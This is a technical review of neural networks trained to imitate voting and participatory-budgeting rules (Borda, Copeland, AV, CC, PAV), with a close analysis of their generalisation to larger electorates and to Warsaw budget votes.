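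Fairstein and colleagues want the outcome not to depend on the order of voters or projects, but their design guarantees this only for voters. Pooling produces a separate vector for each project, using a different seed for each because identical seeds would produce identical vectors. Each place on the project list therefore has its own learned weights, so if two projects swap places on every ballot, their scores may not swap.

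Training may still make the network nearly neutral. In the Euclidean elections the program places projects at random, so no position on the list has an advantage. The Trade-Off families are more worrying because Fairstein and colleagues describe the largest group of voters in Trade-Off AV as the first, and the shared projects in Trade-Off CC as the first on the list. If the stored ballots follow that order, a network could learn to fund the projects at the top of the list without comparing their support. Random renaming, which Caiata and colleagues use, would prevent this, but Fairstein and colleagues do not describe such a step. One could check for the problem by running the trained network on the same Warsaw vote with the projects in several orders and comparing the bundles.

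### From scores to an affordable bundle

The network can give high scores to projects that together cost more than the budget. To get a valid outcome, Fairstein and colleagues fund projects greedily, from the highest score down, until the budget runs out. They report that most scores are close to 0 or 1, so greedy selection mainly matters when the projects with scores near 1 exceed the budget or leave some of it unspent.

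Suppose the budget is 1 and the network produces these scores.

| Project | Score | Cost | Decision | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.98 | 0.6 | Fund | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.95 | 0.5 | Skip, too expensive | 0.4 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.3 | Fund | 0.1 |
| S | 0.05 | 0.1 | Fund | 0 |

The program funds S even though the network scored it close to 0, because S is the only other project that fits the remaining budget. This example assumes that the program skips a project it cannot afford and continues down the list. If it stopped at Q, it would fund only P and leave 40% of the budget unspent. Fairstein and colleagues don't say which version they use.

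Greedy selection guarantees an affordable bundle, but not the best one for the given scores. A project with a score of 0.98 that costs 0.9 displaces two projects with scores of 0.97 that cost 0.45 each. The selection step uses prices only to check what still fits, so the network's scores have to reflect value for money.

### Copying every ballot 100 times

Replacing each ballot in an election with 100 copies of it does not change the outcome under AV, CC or PAV, including any ties. These rules score a bundle by summing over voters, so every bundle's score becomes exactly 100 times as large. The costs and the budget stay the same, so the same bundles are affordable and the same ones score highest. The outcome also stays the same under the six one-winner rules, because every count and head-to-head margin they use grows by a factor of 100.

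Attention pooling passes it too. For a given seed, let aᵢ be the attention strength of ballot *i* before scaling, which is exp(q·kᵢ/√d). The pooled vector is built from

(Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ) / (Σᵢ aᵢ)

With 100 copies of every ballot, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow by a factor of 100, so the result doesn't change. For instance, two ballots with strengths 3 and 1 and values 10 and 2 give (30 + 2)/4 = 8, and 100 copies of each give 3,200/400 = 8. The later layers in Fairstein and colleagues' revised network take only the pooled vectors and the costs as input, so each project's score also stays the same.

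The first version fails the test because the costs are an extra row among the ballots and share the attention weight with them. If all rows were weighted equally, the cost row would get 1/101 of the weight with 100 voters and 1/10,001 with 10,000. Adding the costs after pooling solves both this problem and the memory problem.

Sum pooling has no such guarantee. With 100 copies of each ballot, the total that reaches ρ is 100 times as large. This does no harm if ρ only picks out the largest entry, as it can for Borda. But a network trained on elections with 100 voters might learn to fund projects with more than 50 approvals, and in an election with 10,000 voters it would then fund almost everything. Anil and Bao's networks rescale the numbers between layers, which can counteract much of this growth but does not cancel it exactly.

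In *On Transferring Transferability*, Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) study the same question for sets, graphs and point clouds. They prove that DeepSets is compatible with copying when it averages but not when it sums. They also fed random samples of increasing size to untrained networks. The outputs diverged under sum pooling and converged to a fixed value under averaging, with an error that shrank in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* items.

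The comparison reverses for blank ballots. Adding voters who approve nothing doesn't change the outcome under AV, CC or PAV. If φ turns a blank ballot into zeros, adding blank ballots also leaves a sum unchanged, but it shrinks an average. An attention network has to learn to give blank ballots almost no weight.

| Network | Anonymous by construction | Neutral by construction | Number of voters | Number of candidates | Same output after copying |
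|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron on raw ballots | No | No | Up to a maximum | Up to a maximum | No guarantee |
| DeepSets | Yes | No | Any | Up to a maximum | With averaging, not with a sum |
| Set Transformer | Yes | No | Any that fits in memory | Up to a maximum | Yes, without a cost row |
| Graph isomorphism network | Yes | No | Any | Up to a maximum | No guarantee |
| DeepVoting | Yes | No | Any | Fixed | Yes |
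| GEVN | Yes | Yes | Any | Any | Depends on how it combines messages |
| Fairstein and colleagues' revised network | Yes | No | Any that fits in memory | Up to 50 | Yes |

Copying does not fully establish that learned rules carry over to large elections. It covers only electorates that are exact multiples of smaller ones, and it shows only that the network's answer stays the same, though that answer may have been wrong. Levin and colleagues extend the argument to electorates that are merely similar. If a network is continuous, it gives projects nearly the same scores in two electorates with nearly the same share of each type of ballot. But a small change in scores can still change the bundle, because swapping two projects in the ranking can be enough to change what greedy selection picks. The argument is therefore weakest for close contests. It also assumes a fixed list of projects, so it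 does not cover a vote with more projects.

### What universality theorems guarantee

A universality theorem states that a type of network can represent, or approximate as closely as desired, every function in some large class. Zaheer and colleagues proved that if the possible items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every function that ignores their order has the form ρ(Σφ). In an election with three candidates, for example, there are six possible rankings, and an anonymous rule can depend only on how many voters cast each one. If φ marks which of the six rankings a ballot contains, the sum gives the six counts, and ρ can apply any anonymous rule to them.

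This construction quickly becomes impractical, because ten candidates have 3,628,800 possible rankings and 36 projects have about 69 billion possible approval ballots. With at most 99 voters, one number can hold all the counts, for instance if each ballot of the first type adds 1, each of the second type adds 100, each of the third adds 10,000 and so on. But ρ would then have to extract the counts from the digits of an enormous number, which is hard for a network to learn. When the items are real numbers between 0 and 1, *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) proves that a sum can represent every continuous function of *M* items if φ outputs at least *M* + 1 numbers, so the guarantee requires a wider network for a larger set.

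Lee and colleagues prove that the Set Transformer is universal, and Anil and Bao prove that the graph isomorphism network is universal on elections without ties. Attention gives the same output when every ballot in an election is repeated 100 times, so a Set Transformer that receives only the ballots cannot represent a rule that funds a project only if at least 200 people approve it. Lee and colleagues' theorem therefore cannot cover electorates of varying size in which ballots repeat. This limit does not affect AV, CC or PAV, which have no such threshold.

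Li and colleagues claim that the GEVN is universal too, but a small election is a counterexample. Eight voters cast the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC, ABDC, BDCA, DCAB and CABD, so every candidate appears in every position exactly twice. Copeland elects B, who beats C and D by five to three and loses only to A. The GEVN starts with identical candidate nodes and identical voter nodes. Each voter has one edge for each position and each candidate has two edges for each position, so every layer gives all four candidates the same update. Each candidate therefore ends up with a probability of 1/4, whatever the weights are. The proof of universality matches two similar-looking graphs node by node and assumes that the edges between matched nodes carry the same scores, which need not be true. Such balanced elections are rare, so this example is little evidence about the network's usual accuracy.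 DeepSets can handle this election because φ takes a whole ballot as input and can encode which candidates rank above which others.

Even when a theorem holds, it guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights, improves them in small steps, and may never reach suitable ones. Lee and colleagues trained several networks to output the largest number in a set. DeepSets with sum pooling, which is universal, had an average error of 1.90, compared with 0.21 for the Set Transformer and 0.14 for a network that pools by taking the maximum. Matone and colleagues trained a network on rank-frequency tables, which contain all the information needed to find the Borda winner. With 11 candidates, it found that winner in 8.6% of elections, about as often as random guessing. Given the weighted tournament instead, the same kind of network found the winner in 93.4%.

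Universality doesn't help with extrapolation either. A universal network can represent Borda, but it can also represent a rule that follows Borda up to 99 voters and plurality from 100 voters on. Both rules fit every training election with up to 99 voters equally well. Attention pooling excludes this hybrid because it must give a nine-voter election and 100 copies of it the same winner. A design can therefore rule out some wrong ways of extending a rule if its built-in assumptions match the rule. Zaheer and colleagues trained DeepSets, whose pooling step is addition, to add up sets of at most ten digits. On sets of up to 100 digits, it remained far more accurate than two networks that read the digits in sequence. In Levin and colleagues' tests on larger sets, averaging worked best when the answer depended on the overall distribution of the items, while taking the maximum worked best for finding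 the point farthest from the centre.

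## How well networks copy one-winner rules

The standard imitation experiment is Anil and Bao's. They trained a separate network for each target rule on random elections with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 candidates. Each of the 320,000 training steps used 64 new elections, or about 20 million per network. They trained the multilayer perceptron, which learned more slowly, on three times as many elections. They removed elections with tied winners, except for Kemeny, for which their solver could not detect ties efficiently. They then measured how often each network picked the target rule's winner in new elections.

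| Network | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Maximin | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set Transformer | 100% | 99% | 82% | 80% | 94% |
| Graph isomorphism network | 100% | 99% | 81% | 77% | 82% |
| DeepSets | 100% | 96% | 83% | 78% | 89% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 100% | 95% | 81% | 75% | 76% |

All four networks copied plurality perfectly and Borda almost perfectly, but they missed the Copeland or maximin winner in about one election in five. The 94% figure for Kemeny comes from elections with at most ten candidates, so it does not mean that Kemeny is easier to copy than Copeland. Anil and Bao give no Copeland figure for random elections of that size.

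### More voters than in training

Anil and Bao also tested the networks on elections with up to 199 voters, twice the training maximum. These are the Set Transformer's results.

| Target rule | 2–49 voters | 50–99 | 100–149 | 150–199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Borda | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Copeland | 83% | 81% | 81% | 80% |
| Maximin | 83% | 77% | 76% | 74% |
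| Kemeny | 94% | 94% | 93% | 92% |

Accuracy does not drop suddenly at 100 voters, where the training range ends. The largest fall is for maximin and happens within the training range, between the first two columns. Larger random elections are probably just harder, because a one-vote lead is 5% of the electorate with 20 voters and less than 1% with 150. Across all the networks, the largest drop beyond the training range is on Kemeny, where the graph network, whose internal totals grow with the electorate, falls from 81% with 50–99 voters to 76% with 150–199.

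An and Du write that generalisation in this experiment depends critically on changes in profile size. The results show only a weak dependence, but they cover profiles only up to double the training size, while a city vote with 3,000 voters would be 30 times the training maximum.

### Real rankings

Anil and Bao tested the networks on real data from Netflix film ratings, a Japanese survey of sushi preferences, and rankings of puzzles by workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace. The networks had trained only on random rankings, yet each matched every target rule at least 96% of the time. The Set Transformer's accuracy on Copeland rose from 82% to between 98% and 100%.

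These elections had only three, four or ten candidates, which probably explains part of the improvement. Anil and Bao also drew random samples of only 2 to 99 voters from each election, to test new kinds of rankings separately from new sizes. The full Netflix elections had 448 to 1,860 voters, the puzzle elections nearly 800 and the sushi survey 5,000. Three of the four networks could have taken the full elections as input, but Anil and Bao never tested real rankings and larger electorates together.

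Real elections also tend to have a clear winner. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, gathered 7,582 elections from sources such as sports results, music charts and city statistics, and drew samples with 15 candidates and 30 voters. Of these samples, 86% had a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Copeland, maximin and Kemeny always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Borda usually does too, so Borda and Copeland chose the same winner in 84% of all samples. They agreed in only 56% of the samples without a Condorcet winner, even after Boehmer and Schaar left out the unusual city rankings.

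On data like these, a program that computed Borda would pick Copeland's winner 84% of the time. With three or four candidates, it would probably do so more often. Anil and Bao's results on real data therefore show that the networks find the right winner when most rules agree on it. A stricter test would count only the elections where the target rule and Borda disagree.

### More candidates than in training

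Li and colleagues tested whether a network could handle more candidates than it saw in training, which Anil and Bao's networks cannot do. They trained their graph network, the GEVN, on 100,000 random elections with 3 to 50 voters and 2 to 10 candidates. They used elections with 75 voters and 15 candidates to choose the best version from each training run, then tested that version on elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates. They also tested it on real data, using ballots from an experiment in Grenoble during the 2017 French presidential election and film ratings from MovieLens.

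| Target rule | Random: 75 voters, 15 candidates | Random: 100 voters, 20 candidates | Grenoble: 50 voters, 5 candidates | MovieLens: 100 voters, 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Borda | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copeland | 76% | 78% | 92% | 89% |
| Maximin | 73% | 70% | 92% | 90% |
| Single transferable vote | 53% | 49% | 95% | 87% |

The perfect score for Borda is less impressive than it looks, because the network only has to add up the scores on the edges at each candidate. Each edge's score is 1 − *r*/*m* for position *r* among *m* candidates, which equals the Borda points divided by *m*.

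Plurality is harder to compute from this input. A score of 0.9 means first place among ten candidates but second place among 20, where first place scores 0.95. The network therefore has to compare each score with the voter's other scores, and in the test it received scores above 0.9 for the first time. This may be why accuracy fell to 92%.

For Copeland and maximin, the results are only slightly below those of Anil and Bao, whose test elections had no more candidates than their training elections, so most of the error probably comes from the rules themselves rather than the extra candidates. Accuracy on random elections of the training size would settle the question, but Li and colleagues do not report it. A GEVN with a tenth as many weights did about equally well on every rule, so a larger network of the same design seems unlikely to help.

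Single transferable vote was the hardest rule to copy, with 49% accuracy, though guessing among 20 candidates would average only 5%. With 20 candidates, the rule can require up to 18 eliminations, each dependent on the earlier ones, and the GEVN has only four layers to compute them. Ties probably add to the problem. With 100 voters ranking 20 candidates, each candidate averages only five first places, so several will often tie for last, and Li and colleagues' definition of the rule does not specify which one to eliminate. With the five Grenoble candidates, the rule requires at most three eliminations, and accuracy was 95%.

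The MovieLens test comes closest to combining real rankings with a larger electorate. It has twice as many voters as the largest training election, but its number of candidates is within the training range.

Li and colleagues also report that the GEVN far outperforms DeepSets, which found the Borda winner in at most 46% of elections with 75 voters and ten candidates. But Anil and Bao's DeepSets, which had about ten times as many weights and trained on 200 times as many different elections, reached 96% on Borda. The low figure is therefore probably due more to how Li and colleagues trained DeepSets than to the limits of the design.

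### Why totals are easier than contests

Other groups have found a similar order of difficulty. Kujawska, Slavkovik and Rückmann (2020), in *Predicting the Winners of Borda, Kemeny and Dodgson Elections with Supervised Machine Learning*, tried several standard machine learning methods on elections with 20 candidates and 25 voters. The best results were about 99% for Borda and 85% for Kemeny. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained three kinds of network on elections with up to 77 voters and seven candidates. They kept tied elections and required the networks to output the exact set of winners. Plurality was again the easiest rule and Copeland the hardest. Even accurate networks often violated anonymity or neutrality.

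Under plurality and Borda, each ballot adds separately to each candidate's total. Copeland instead adds up the votes in each head-to-head contest, reduces each contest to a win or a loss, and then counts each candidate's wins. Reducing contests to wins or losses makes the outcome very sensitive to small changes in the votes.

In the earlier nine-voter example, B wins under both Borda and Copeland, but beats A by only five to four. If one of the three voters who rank C over B over A moves A above B, the Borda totals for A, B and C change from 8, 11 and 8 to 9, 10 and 8, and B still wins. But A now beats B by five to four, B still beats C, and C still beats A. Each candidate has one win, so this single swap turns a clear Copeland victory into a three-way tie. A network's outputs change gradually as its inputs change, so it has to learn a very steep response to copy this jump.

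How hard a rule is to copy also depends on how the ballots are encoded. Anil and Bao encode ballots as ones and zeros, so plurality only requires adding up the entries for first place. DeepSets found the plurality winner in 83% of elections when Li and colleagues gave it ballots in that form, but in only 48% when they gave it Borda scores instead.

Matone and colleagues show the same effect for Copeland. They trained their DeepVoting networks, which have a hundredth as many weights as Anil and Bao's, on random elections with 44 voters and 11 candidates. Given the tournament table of head-to-head winners, their network found the Copeland winner every time. Matone and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 83% of Anil and Bao's best network. But their program does the difficult part of the rule, working out the head-to-head contests, before the network starts. The network then only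 has to add up each candidate's wins.

Their best results for the other rules were 99.9% for plurality, 93% for Borda, 91% for maximin and 45% for single transferable vote, which needs more information than any of their tables contains.

As with Borda and the rank-frequency table, a network can fail even when its input contains the information it needs. The weighted tournament adds vote shares to the plain tournament's wins and losses, but training on it failed. The network found the Copeland winner in only 8.7% of elections, about the same as guessing among 11 candidates. Comparing a learned rule with random guessing can catch such failures before anyone draws conclusions about the rule or the design.

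### Small networks on new elections

Matone and colleagues also tested their networks, unchanged, on elections with 199 voters. The Copeland network that used the tournament table still made essentially no errors. This is expected, because every entry in that table is a win, a loss or a tie, however many people vote.

The networks did worse on plurality. They output a probability for each candidate, and the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the correct ones. For the plurality network that used rank frequencies, the loss rose from 0 to 0.04. A completely wrong answer has a loss of only about 0.18, so the network put about 22% of the probability on the wrong candidates. Matone and colleagues describe the increases across their networks as very mild, but they do not report how often this network's top choice was wrong.

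This probably happens because the network's training elections included no leads this narrow. With 44 voters, the leading candidate is either tied or ahead by at least 1/44 of the vote, about 2.3%. The network learned to split the probability evenly when there is a tie and to give it all to the leader otherwise. With 199 voters, a one-vote lead is 0.5%, which falls between a tie and the smallest lead seen in training, so the network probably gives the leader more than an even share of the probability but not all of it. Training on electorates of many sizes should reduce this problem.

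The networks copied Borda less accurately on real rankings than on random ones. Matone and colleagues tested their networks on 6,945 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Copeland accuracy with the tournament table was still 98%, but Borda accuracy fell from 93% to 61% with the weighted tournament and from 84% to 40% with all three tables combined. The Copeland results support their conclusion that networks trained on random rankings generalise very effectively, but the Borda results do not.

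The drop for Borda probably comes from training only on random rankings with 44 voters. In those elections nearly every contest is close, with each side usually getting between 35% and 65% of the vote. Real voters agree with one another more, so many contests are lopsided and the network receives numbers that were rare or absent in training. Anil and Bao also trained on random rankings, but some of their elections had only a few voters, which makes lopsided contests common. This may be one reason their networks did better on real data.

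### The drift towards Borda

An early experiment seemed to show that neural networks are biased toward the Borda rule. Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2020), in *Voting*, trained small multilayer perceptrons on random elections with 7 to 11 voters and 3 to 5 candidates. Some networks learned from plurality winners, some from Borda winners and some from Condorcet winners, using only elections that had one. They then checked how often each network chose a winner under each of several rules. These are the results for 11 voters and 5 candidates after training on 1,000 elections.

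| Training winners | Agrees with Copeland | Agrees with Borda | Agrees with plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 77% | 80% | 63% |
| Borda | 77% | 81% | 63% |
| Plurality | 61% | 62% | 53% |

All the networks matched Borda most often, even those trained on other rules. The network trained on plurality winners matched plurality in only 53% of elections and Borda in 62%. Adding a third layer made little difference.

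For networks trained on Condorcet winners, the tendency to agree more with Borda than with Copeland weakened with more training data. With four candidates, it reversed after about 1,100 training elections, and at 3,000 the networks agreed with Copeland 97% of the time and with Borda 91%. With five candidates, they still agreed slightly more with Borda at 3,000 elections, by 89% to 88%.

The way Burka and colleagues entered the ballots probably contributed to the drift. They rejected one format because it favoured Borda, and instead described each ballot as a list of yes-or-no comparisons, such as whether the voter ranks A above B. But a candidate's Borda points on a ballot equal the number of these comparisons the candidate wins, so a Borda score is still a simple sum of the inputs. Plurality is harder because the network has to detect when a candidate wins all four comparisons on the same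 ballot. Burka and colleagues caution that their result may only show that the network suits Borda's linear structure.

With enough data and a suitable input, the drift disappears for plurality. Anil and Bao's multilayer perceptron copied plurality perfectly after training on about 60 million elections. The drift may persist for Copeland. When Matone and colleagues gave a network only the tournament table, which is all that Copeland uses, it found the Borda winner in 83% of random elections. This suggests that the Borda and Copeland winners are the same in roughly four out of five such elections. Anil and Bao report a similar accuracy for their Copeland network, as do Li and colleagues. Neither team reports how often its network elected the Borda winner instead of the Copeland winner, so an accuracy of about 80% could come from a network that has learned most of Copeland or from one that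 mainly computes Borda.

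## From small synthetic votes to real city budgets: approval voting, Chamberlin-Courant and proportional approval voting

Anil and Bao's largest test elections had only twice as many voters as their training elections. Fairstein and colleagues tested a much larger increase. They trained their revised network, which condenses all the ballots into one vector per project, on 60,000 synthetic elections. The largest of these had 909 voters, and those in the Euclidean family had at most 100. They then tested the network on synthetic elections with up to 50,000 voters and on 130 real budget votes from Warsaw districts, held from 2017 to 2021.

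The Warsaw votes averaged 2,982 voters (ranging from 50 to 10,000) and 36 projects (ranging from 20 to 50). The average vote had about 30 times as many voters as the largest Euclidean training election. Training took seven days on a graphics card and used no real ballots. Fairstein and colleagues trained separate networks on the solver's bundles for AV, CC and PAV (implicit training), and two more on the welfare and representation losses (explicit training).

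### Two ratios and one error

Fairstein and colleagues score every bundle on two ratios. The welfare ratio is the number of approvals the bundle receives, divided by the most any affordable bundle could receive. The representation ratio is the number of voters who approve at least one project in the bundle, divided by the highest such number for any affordable bundle. Exact AV always has a welfare ratio of 1, and exact CC always has a representation ratio of 1. In the earlier example with 100 voters and three seats, PAV's committee receives 165 of a possible 198 approvals and represents 99 of a possible 100 voters, so its ratios are 0.83 and 0.99.

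A good imitation has the same ratios as its target, which are not always the highest possible ones. For each test dataset, Fairstein and colleagues average the ratio over all elections, once for the target rule and once for the network. With *t* for the target's average on dataset *d*, *l* for the learned rule's average and *D* for the number of datasets, the error is

√( (1/D) Σ_d (t_d − l_d)² )

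This is the root mean square error. They compute it for welfare and for representation and add the two. The table shows the totals for the datasets with few ties, which are Warsaw, four sizes of Euclidean elections and two sizes of One vs. Many. It leaves out the Trade-Off families, which have many ties.

| Method | AV | CC | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised network, implicit training | 0.013 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
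| Revised network, explicit training | 0.032 | 0.076 | – |
| Sequential baseline | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.204 |
| Original Set Transformer | 1.02 | 0.995 | 1.04 |

The sequential baseline repeatedly adds the project that most increases the target rule's score. The revised network comes far closer to all three rules than this baseline does, and it comes closest to AV.

The published errors are somewhat too small. This comparison covers seven datasets, but the published figures can be reproduced only by dividing by eleven, the number of datasets in the whole study. For example, the AV network's welfare ratio is too low by 0.007 on Warsaw, 0.017 to 0.019 on the Euclidean sets and 0.001 on One vs. Many. Dividing the sum of the squared differences by seven and taking the square root gives an error of 0.014, but the published value is 0.011. The correction raises every total in the table by about a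 quarter and barely changes the ranking of the methods.

The last row has a bigger problem because the original Set Transformer ran out of memory on Warsaw, on the largest Euclidean elections and on the larger One vs. Many elections, and Fairstein and colleagues entered zeros for all three. The published totals include those zeros as if the network had chosen bundles that nobody approves of. On the four datasets it could handle, its total error is about 0.3 for each rule. The revised network's error on the same four is between 0.02 and 0.10, which is still far lower, but the gap is much smaller than in the table. The original design did learn badly, with a welfare ratio of about 0.74 on Euclidean elections of the training size, whichever rule it had trained on.

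Comparing averages is also a lenient test. Suppose the target rule has representation ratios of 0.9 and 1 in two elections, and the network has 1 and 0.9. The averages are equal, so the error is zero, even though the network missed the target in both elections. Jaccard similarity is a stricter measure. It divides the number of projects in both bundles by the number in at least one. Fairstein and colleagues report in an appendix that Jaccard similarity does not change with the size of the electorate.

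### A hundredfold increase in voters

The Euclidean tests give the clearest evidence on the effect of election size, because the program draws all four sets in the same way except for the number of voters.

| Voters | AV network: welfare | CC network: representation | PAV network: representation | Exact AV: representation | Random choice: representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–100 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.828 |
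| 100–500 | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.836 |
| 500–1,000 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.839 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.849 |

The AV network's welfare ratio changes by at most 0.002 as the electorate grows a hundredfold. The other two networks' representation ratios rise slightly, but so does the ratio for random choice, which funds projects at random until the money runs out. The rise probably comes from the elections, since random choice involves no learning.

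The tests with up to 50,000 voters come from the One vs. Many family, in which a few small projects compete with one that would take the whole budget. Size again made almost no difference. The AV network had a welfare ratio of 0.999 on both the smaller and the larger elections, and the CC network had a representation ratio of 0.997 on both.

The central claim about size holds up well on synthetic votes, since the networks do on large electorates what they learned to do on small ones. But the middle columns of the table give some reason to doubt that they learned the right rule. On Euclidean elections, the CC network reaches almost exactly as many voters as exact AV, a rule that isn't designed to reach many voters. The CC network also collects fewer approvals, with a welfare ratio of 0.91 to 0.93 against AV's 1.

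Ties may have made CC hard to learn. In Euclidean elections of the training size, an average of 33.7 bundles tie for reaching the most voters, but implicit training treats only the one that the solver returns as correct. In the same elections, AV has an average of only 1.28 optimal bundles, and PAV nearly always has only one.

### The Warsaw budgets

Warsaw provides a test on ballots cast by real residents, whereas the ballots in the larger synthetic elections were generated from points on a map. These are the averages over the 130 votes.

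| Rule | Welfare ratio | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exact AV | 1 | 0.940 |
| Exact PAV | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| Exact CC | 0.802 | 1 |
| AV network | 0.993 | 0.935 |
| PAV network | 0.980 | 0.937 |
| CC network | 0.883 | 0.964 |
| AV network, explicit training | 0.982 | 0.927 |
| CC network, explicit training | 0.852 | 0.932 |
| Sequential AV | 0.783 | 0.924 |
| Sequential PAV | 0.692 | 0.946 |
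| Sequential CC | 0.558 | 0.950 |
| Random choice | 0.624 | 0.843 |

The AV network collected 99.3% of the approvals that the best affordable bundle would have, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across votes. Random choice collected 62.4%. The network did better here than on Euclidean elections of its own training size, where it averaged 98.2% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Some of those synthetic elections have budgets that cover very few projects, so a single wrong choice can lose a large share of the welfare.

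High representation ratios are less impressive because random choice already gets 0.843. If the best bundle gave 1,000 voters at least one project they approve, random choice would do so for 843, exact AV for 940, the CC network for 964 and exact PAV for 974. The CC network closes about three-quarters of the gap between random choice and the best possible result, but exact AV already closes more than three-fifths.

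Exact PAV reaches slightly more voters than the CC network and collects far more approvals, with a welfare ratio of 0.979 against 0.883. The explicitly trained CC network does worse still, and reaches fewer voters than exact AV.

The CC network's high welfare is a flaw in its imitation of CC, since exact CC has a welfare ratio of only 0.802. A city would hardly object to the extra approvals, but it would have to give up some representation to get them, and PAV offers a better trade-off. Solving PAV exactly seems practical at this size. *Welfare vs. Representation in Participatory Budgeting* (Fairstein, Meir and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of apparently the same 130 votes, found that exact PAV ran quickly on relatively small elections.

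### Did the PAV network learn PAV?

On Warsaw, the PAV network's averages are closer to exact AV than to exact PAV. Its welfare ratio is almost the same as exact PAV's (0.980 against 0.979), but its representation ratio is 0.037 lower, so the differences add up to 0.038. Its differences from exact AV are 0.020 in welfare and 0.003 in representation, which add up to 0.023. The Euclidean elections show the same pattern at all four sizes.

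The PAV network's welfare ratio is also inconclusive, because a slightly inaccurate copy of AV would fall a little short of 1 too. The network trained explicitly on AV is such a copy, and its ratio of 0.982 is nearly the same as the PAV network's.

The variation between votes also suggests that the PAV network behaves more like AV than like exact PAV. In the 2022 study by Fairstein and colleagues, the representation ratio on Warsaw has a spread of 0.054 under exact AV and 0.026 under exact PAV. The PAV network's spread is also 0.054. Exact PAV seldom leaves many voters without a project, but the network seems to do so about as often as AV.

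The One vs. Many elections are better evidence that training on PAV had some effect. In the smaller ones, the representation ratio is 0.823 for exact AV and 0.824 for the AV network, compared with 0.989 for exact PAV and 0.957 for the PAV network. The two networks clearly follow different rules when one large project competes with several small ones. But the PAV network is still not an especially close copy of exact PAV. The sequential baseline is closer, with ratios of 0.925 for welfare and 0.981 for representation, compared with the network's 0.932 and 0.957.

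A direct test would use only the Warsaw votes in which exact AV and exact PAV fund different projects, and would count how often the network's choices match each rule's. The averages cannot replace that count because AV and PAV differ by only 0.021 in welfare and 0.034 in representation on these budgets, so a network can have a small error against PAV without having learned how PAV differs from AV.

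### What the sequential baseline leaves out

The AV network looks strongest against sequential AV (0.993 to 0.783), but this comparison overstates its advantage because the baseline appears to ignore project costs.

Fairstein and colleagues say only that the sequential methods repeatedly take the project with the highest marginal score, but the One vs. Many results show whether the methods divide that score by cost. In the earlier example from that family, three small projects have 100 supporters each and the large project has 230. A method that ignores cost spends the whole budget on the large project and collects 230 approvals, while the three small projects would have collected 300. A method that divides approvals by cost funds the small projects, because each has a rate of 300 approvals per full budget and the large project has a rate of 230.

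In this family, ranking projects by approvals divided by cost always finds the AV optimum. The small projects all have the same price and the same number of supporters, so they offer better value than the large project exactly when they have more approvals in total. A baseline that accounted for cost would therefore have a welfare ratio of 1, whereas sequential AV, sequential CC and sequential PAV all have 0.925. One would expect the three to match if they ignore cost, because they all start with the project that has the most supporters, and that first choice decides the rest.

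The 2022 study by Fairstein and colleagues supports this reading. It defines sequential PAV as adding whichever affordable project raises the PAV score most, and notes that the rule otherwise ignores cost. The rule's welfare ratio for Warsaw was 0.680, close to the 0.692 in the later study. On synthetic elections with 100 projects, most of them cheap and a few expensive, the ratio fell to 0.406, compared with 0.985 for exact PAV.

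Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, report that the vast majority of cities with participatory budgets order projects by votes alone. The AV network would therefore collect roughly a quarter more approvals on the Warsaw budgets than the usual method. Whether this is an improvement depends on what an approval is worth. AV treats a bench and a swimming pool as equal if the same number of people approve them. If voters' satisfaction is instead measured by the money spent on projects they approve, the total satisfaction from a project is its approvals multiplied by its cost. Dividing that by the cost leaves the number of approvals, so under this measure ordering by votes is the same as ordering by value for money.

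### A greedy rule that accounts for cost

The baseline to beat for AV is therefore greedy selection by approvals per unit of cost. Thach and colleagues tested what they call the greedy utilitarian rule on real budget votes, but their description of it needs careful reading. They write that the rule orders projects by number of approvals, and that they used the version in Pabutools, an open-source library for participatory budgeting. According to the library's documentation, COMSOC Community's *Rules module*, each round picks the project with the largest increase in total satisfaction divided by cost and skips any project that no longer fits the budget.

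The two descriptions agree when satisfaction means money spent. When it means the number of approved projects, which is AV's measure, the library orders projects by approvals per unit of cost. Thach and colleagues report results for both measures. Under AV's measure, greedy selection reached 0.964 of the highest possible welfare on 133 votes with fewer than 1,000 voters, and 0.984 on 225 votes with 1,000 or more.

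These figures are close to the AV network's 0.993, and the rule needs no training. But they come from different elections, with only 3 to 25 projects, so they don't show which method would do better on the Warsaw budgets. The match is slightly closer on synthetic elections. Thach and colleagues also generated Euclidean votes modelled on those of Fairstein and colleagues, with 100 to 2,000 voters and 10 to 25 projects. Greedy selection reached 0.981 on these, and the AV network reached between 0.981 and 0.983 on its own Euclidean tests. Running greedy selection on the same 130 Warsaw votes would show which method does better there, and would take very little work.

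This simple rule does well because, as Faliszewski and colleagues explain, greedy selection by value for money is optimal up to one project. This means that adding a certain unfunded project for free would always bring the total number of approvals at least up to the best possible. One project matters less when the budget covers more of them. Suppose greedy selection funds 12 projects, and the extra project has no more approvals than the average funded one. The best possible total is then at most 13 times that average, so greedy selection achieves at least 12/13, or 92%, of it.

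*Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (Baychkov, Brill and Peters, 2025) shows that greedy selection achieves at least a fraction 1 − *c*/*b* of the highest possible welfare, where *c* is the cost of the most expensive project and *b* is the budget. If no project costs more than a tenth of the budget, this fraction is at least 90%.

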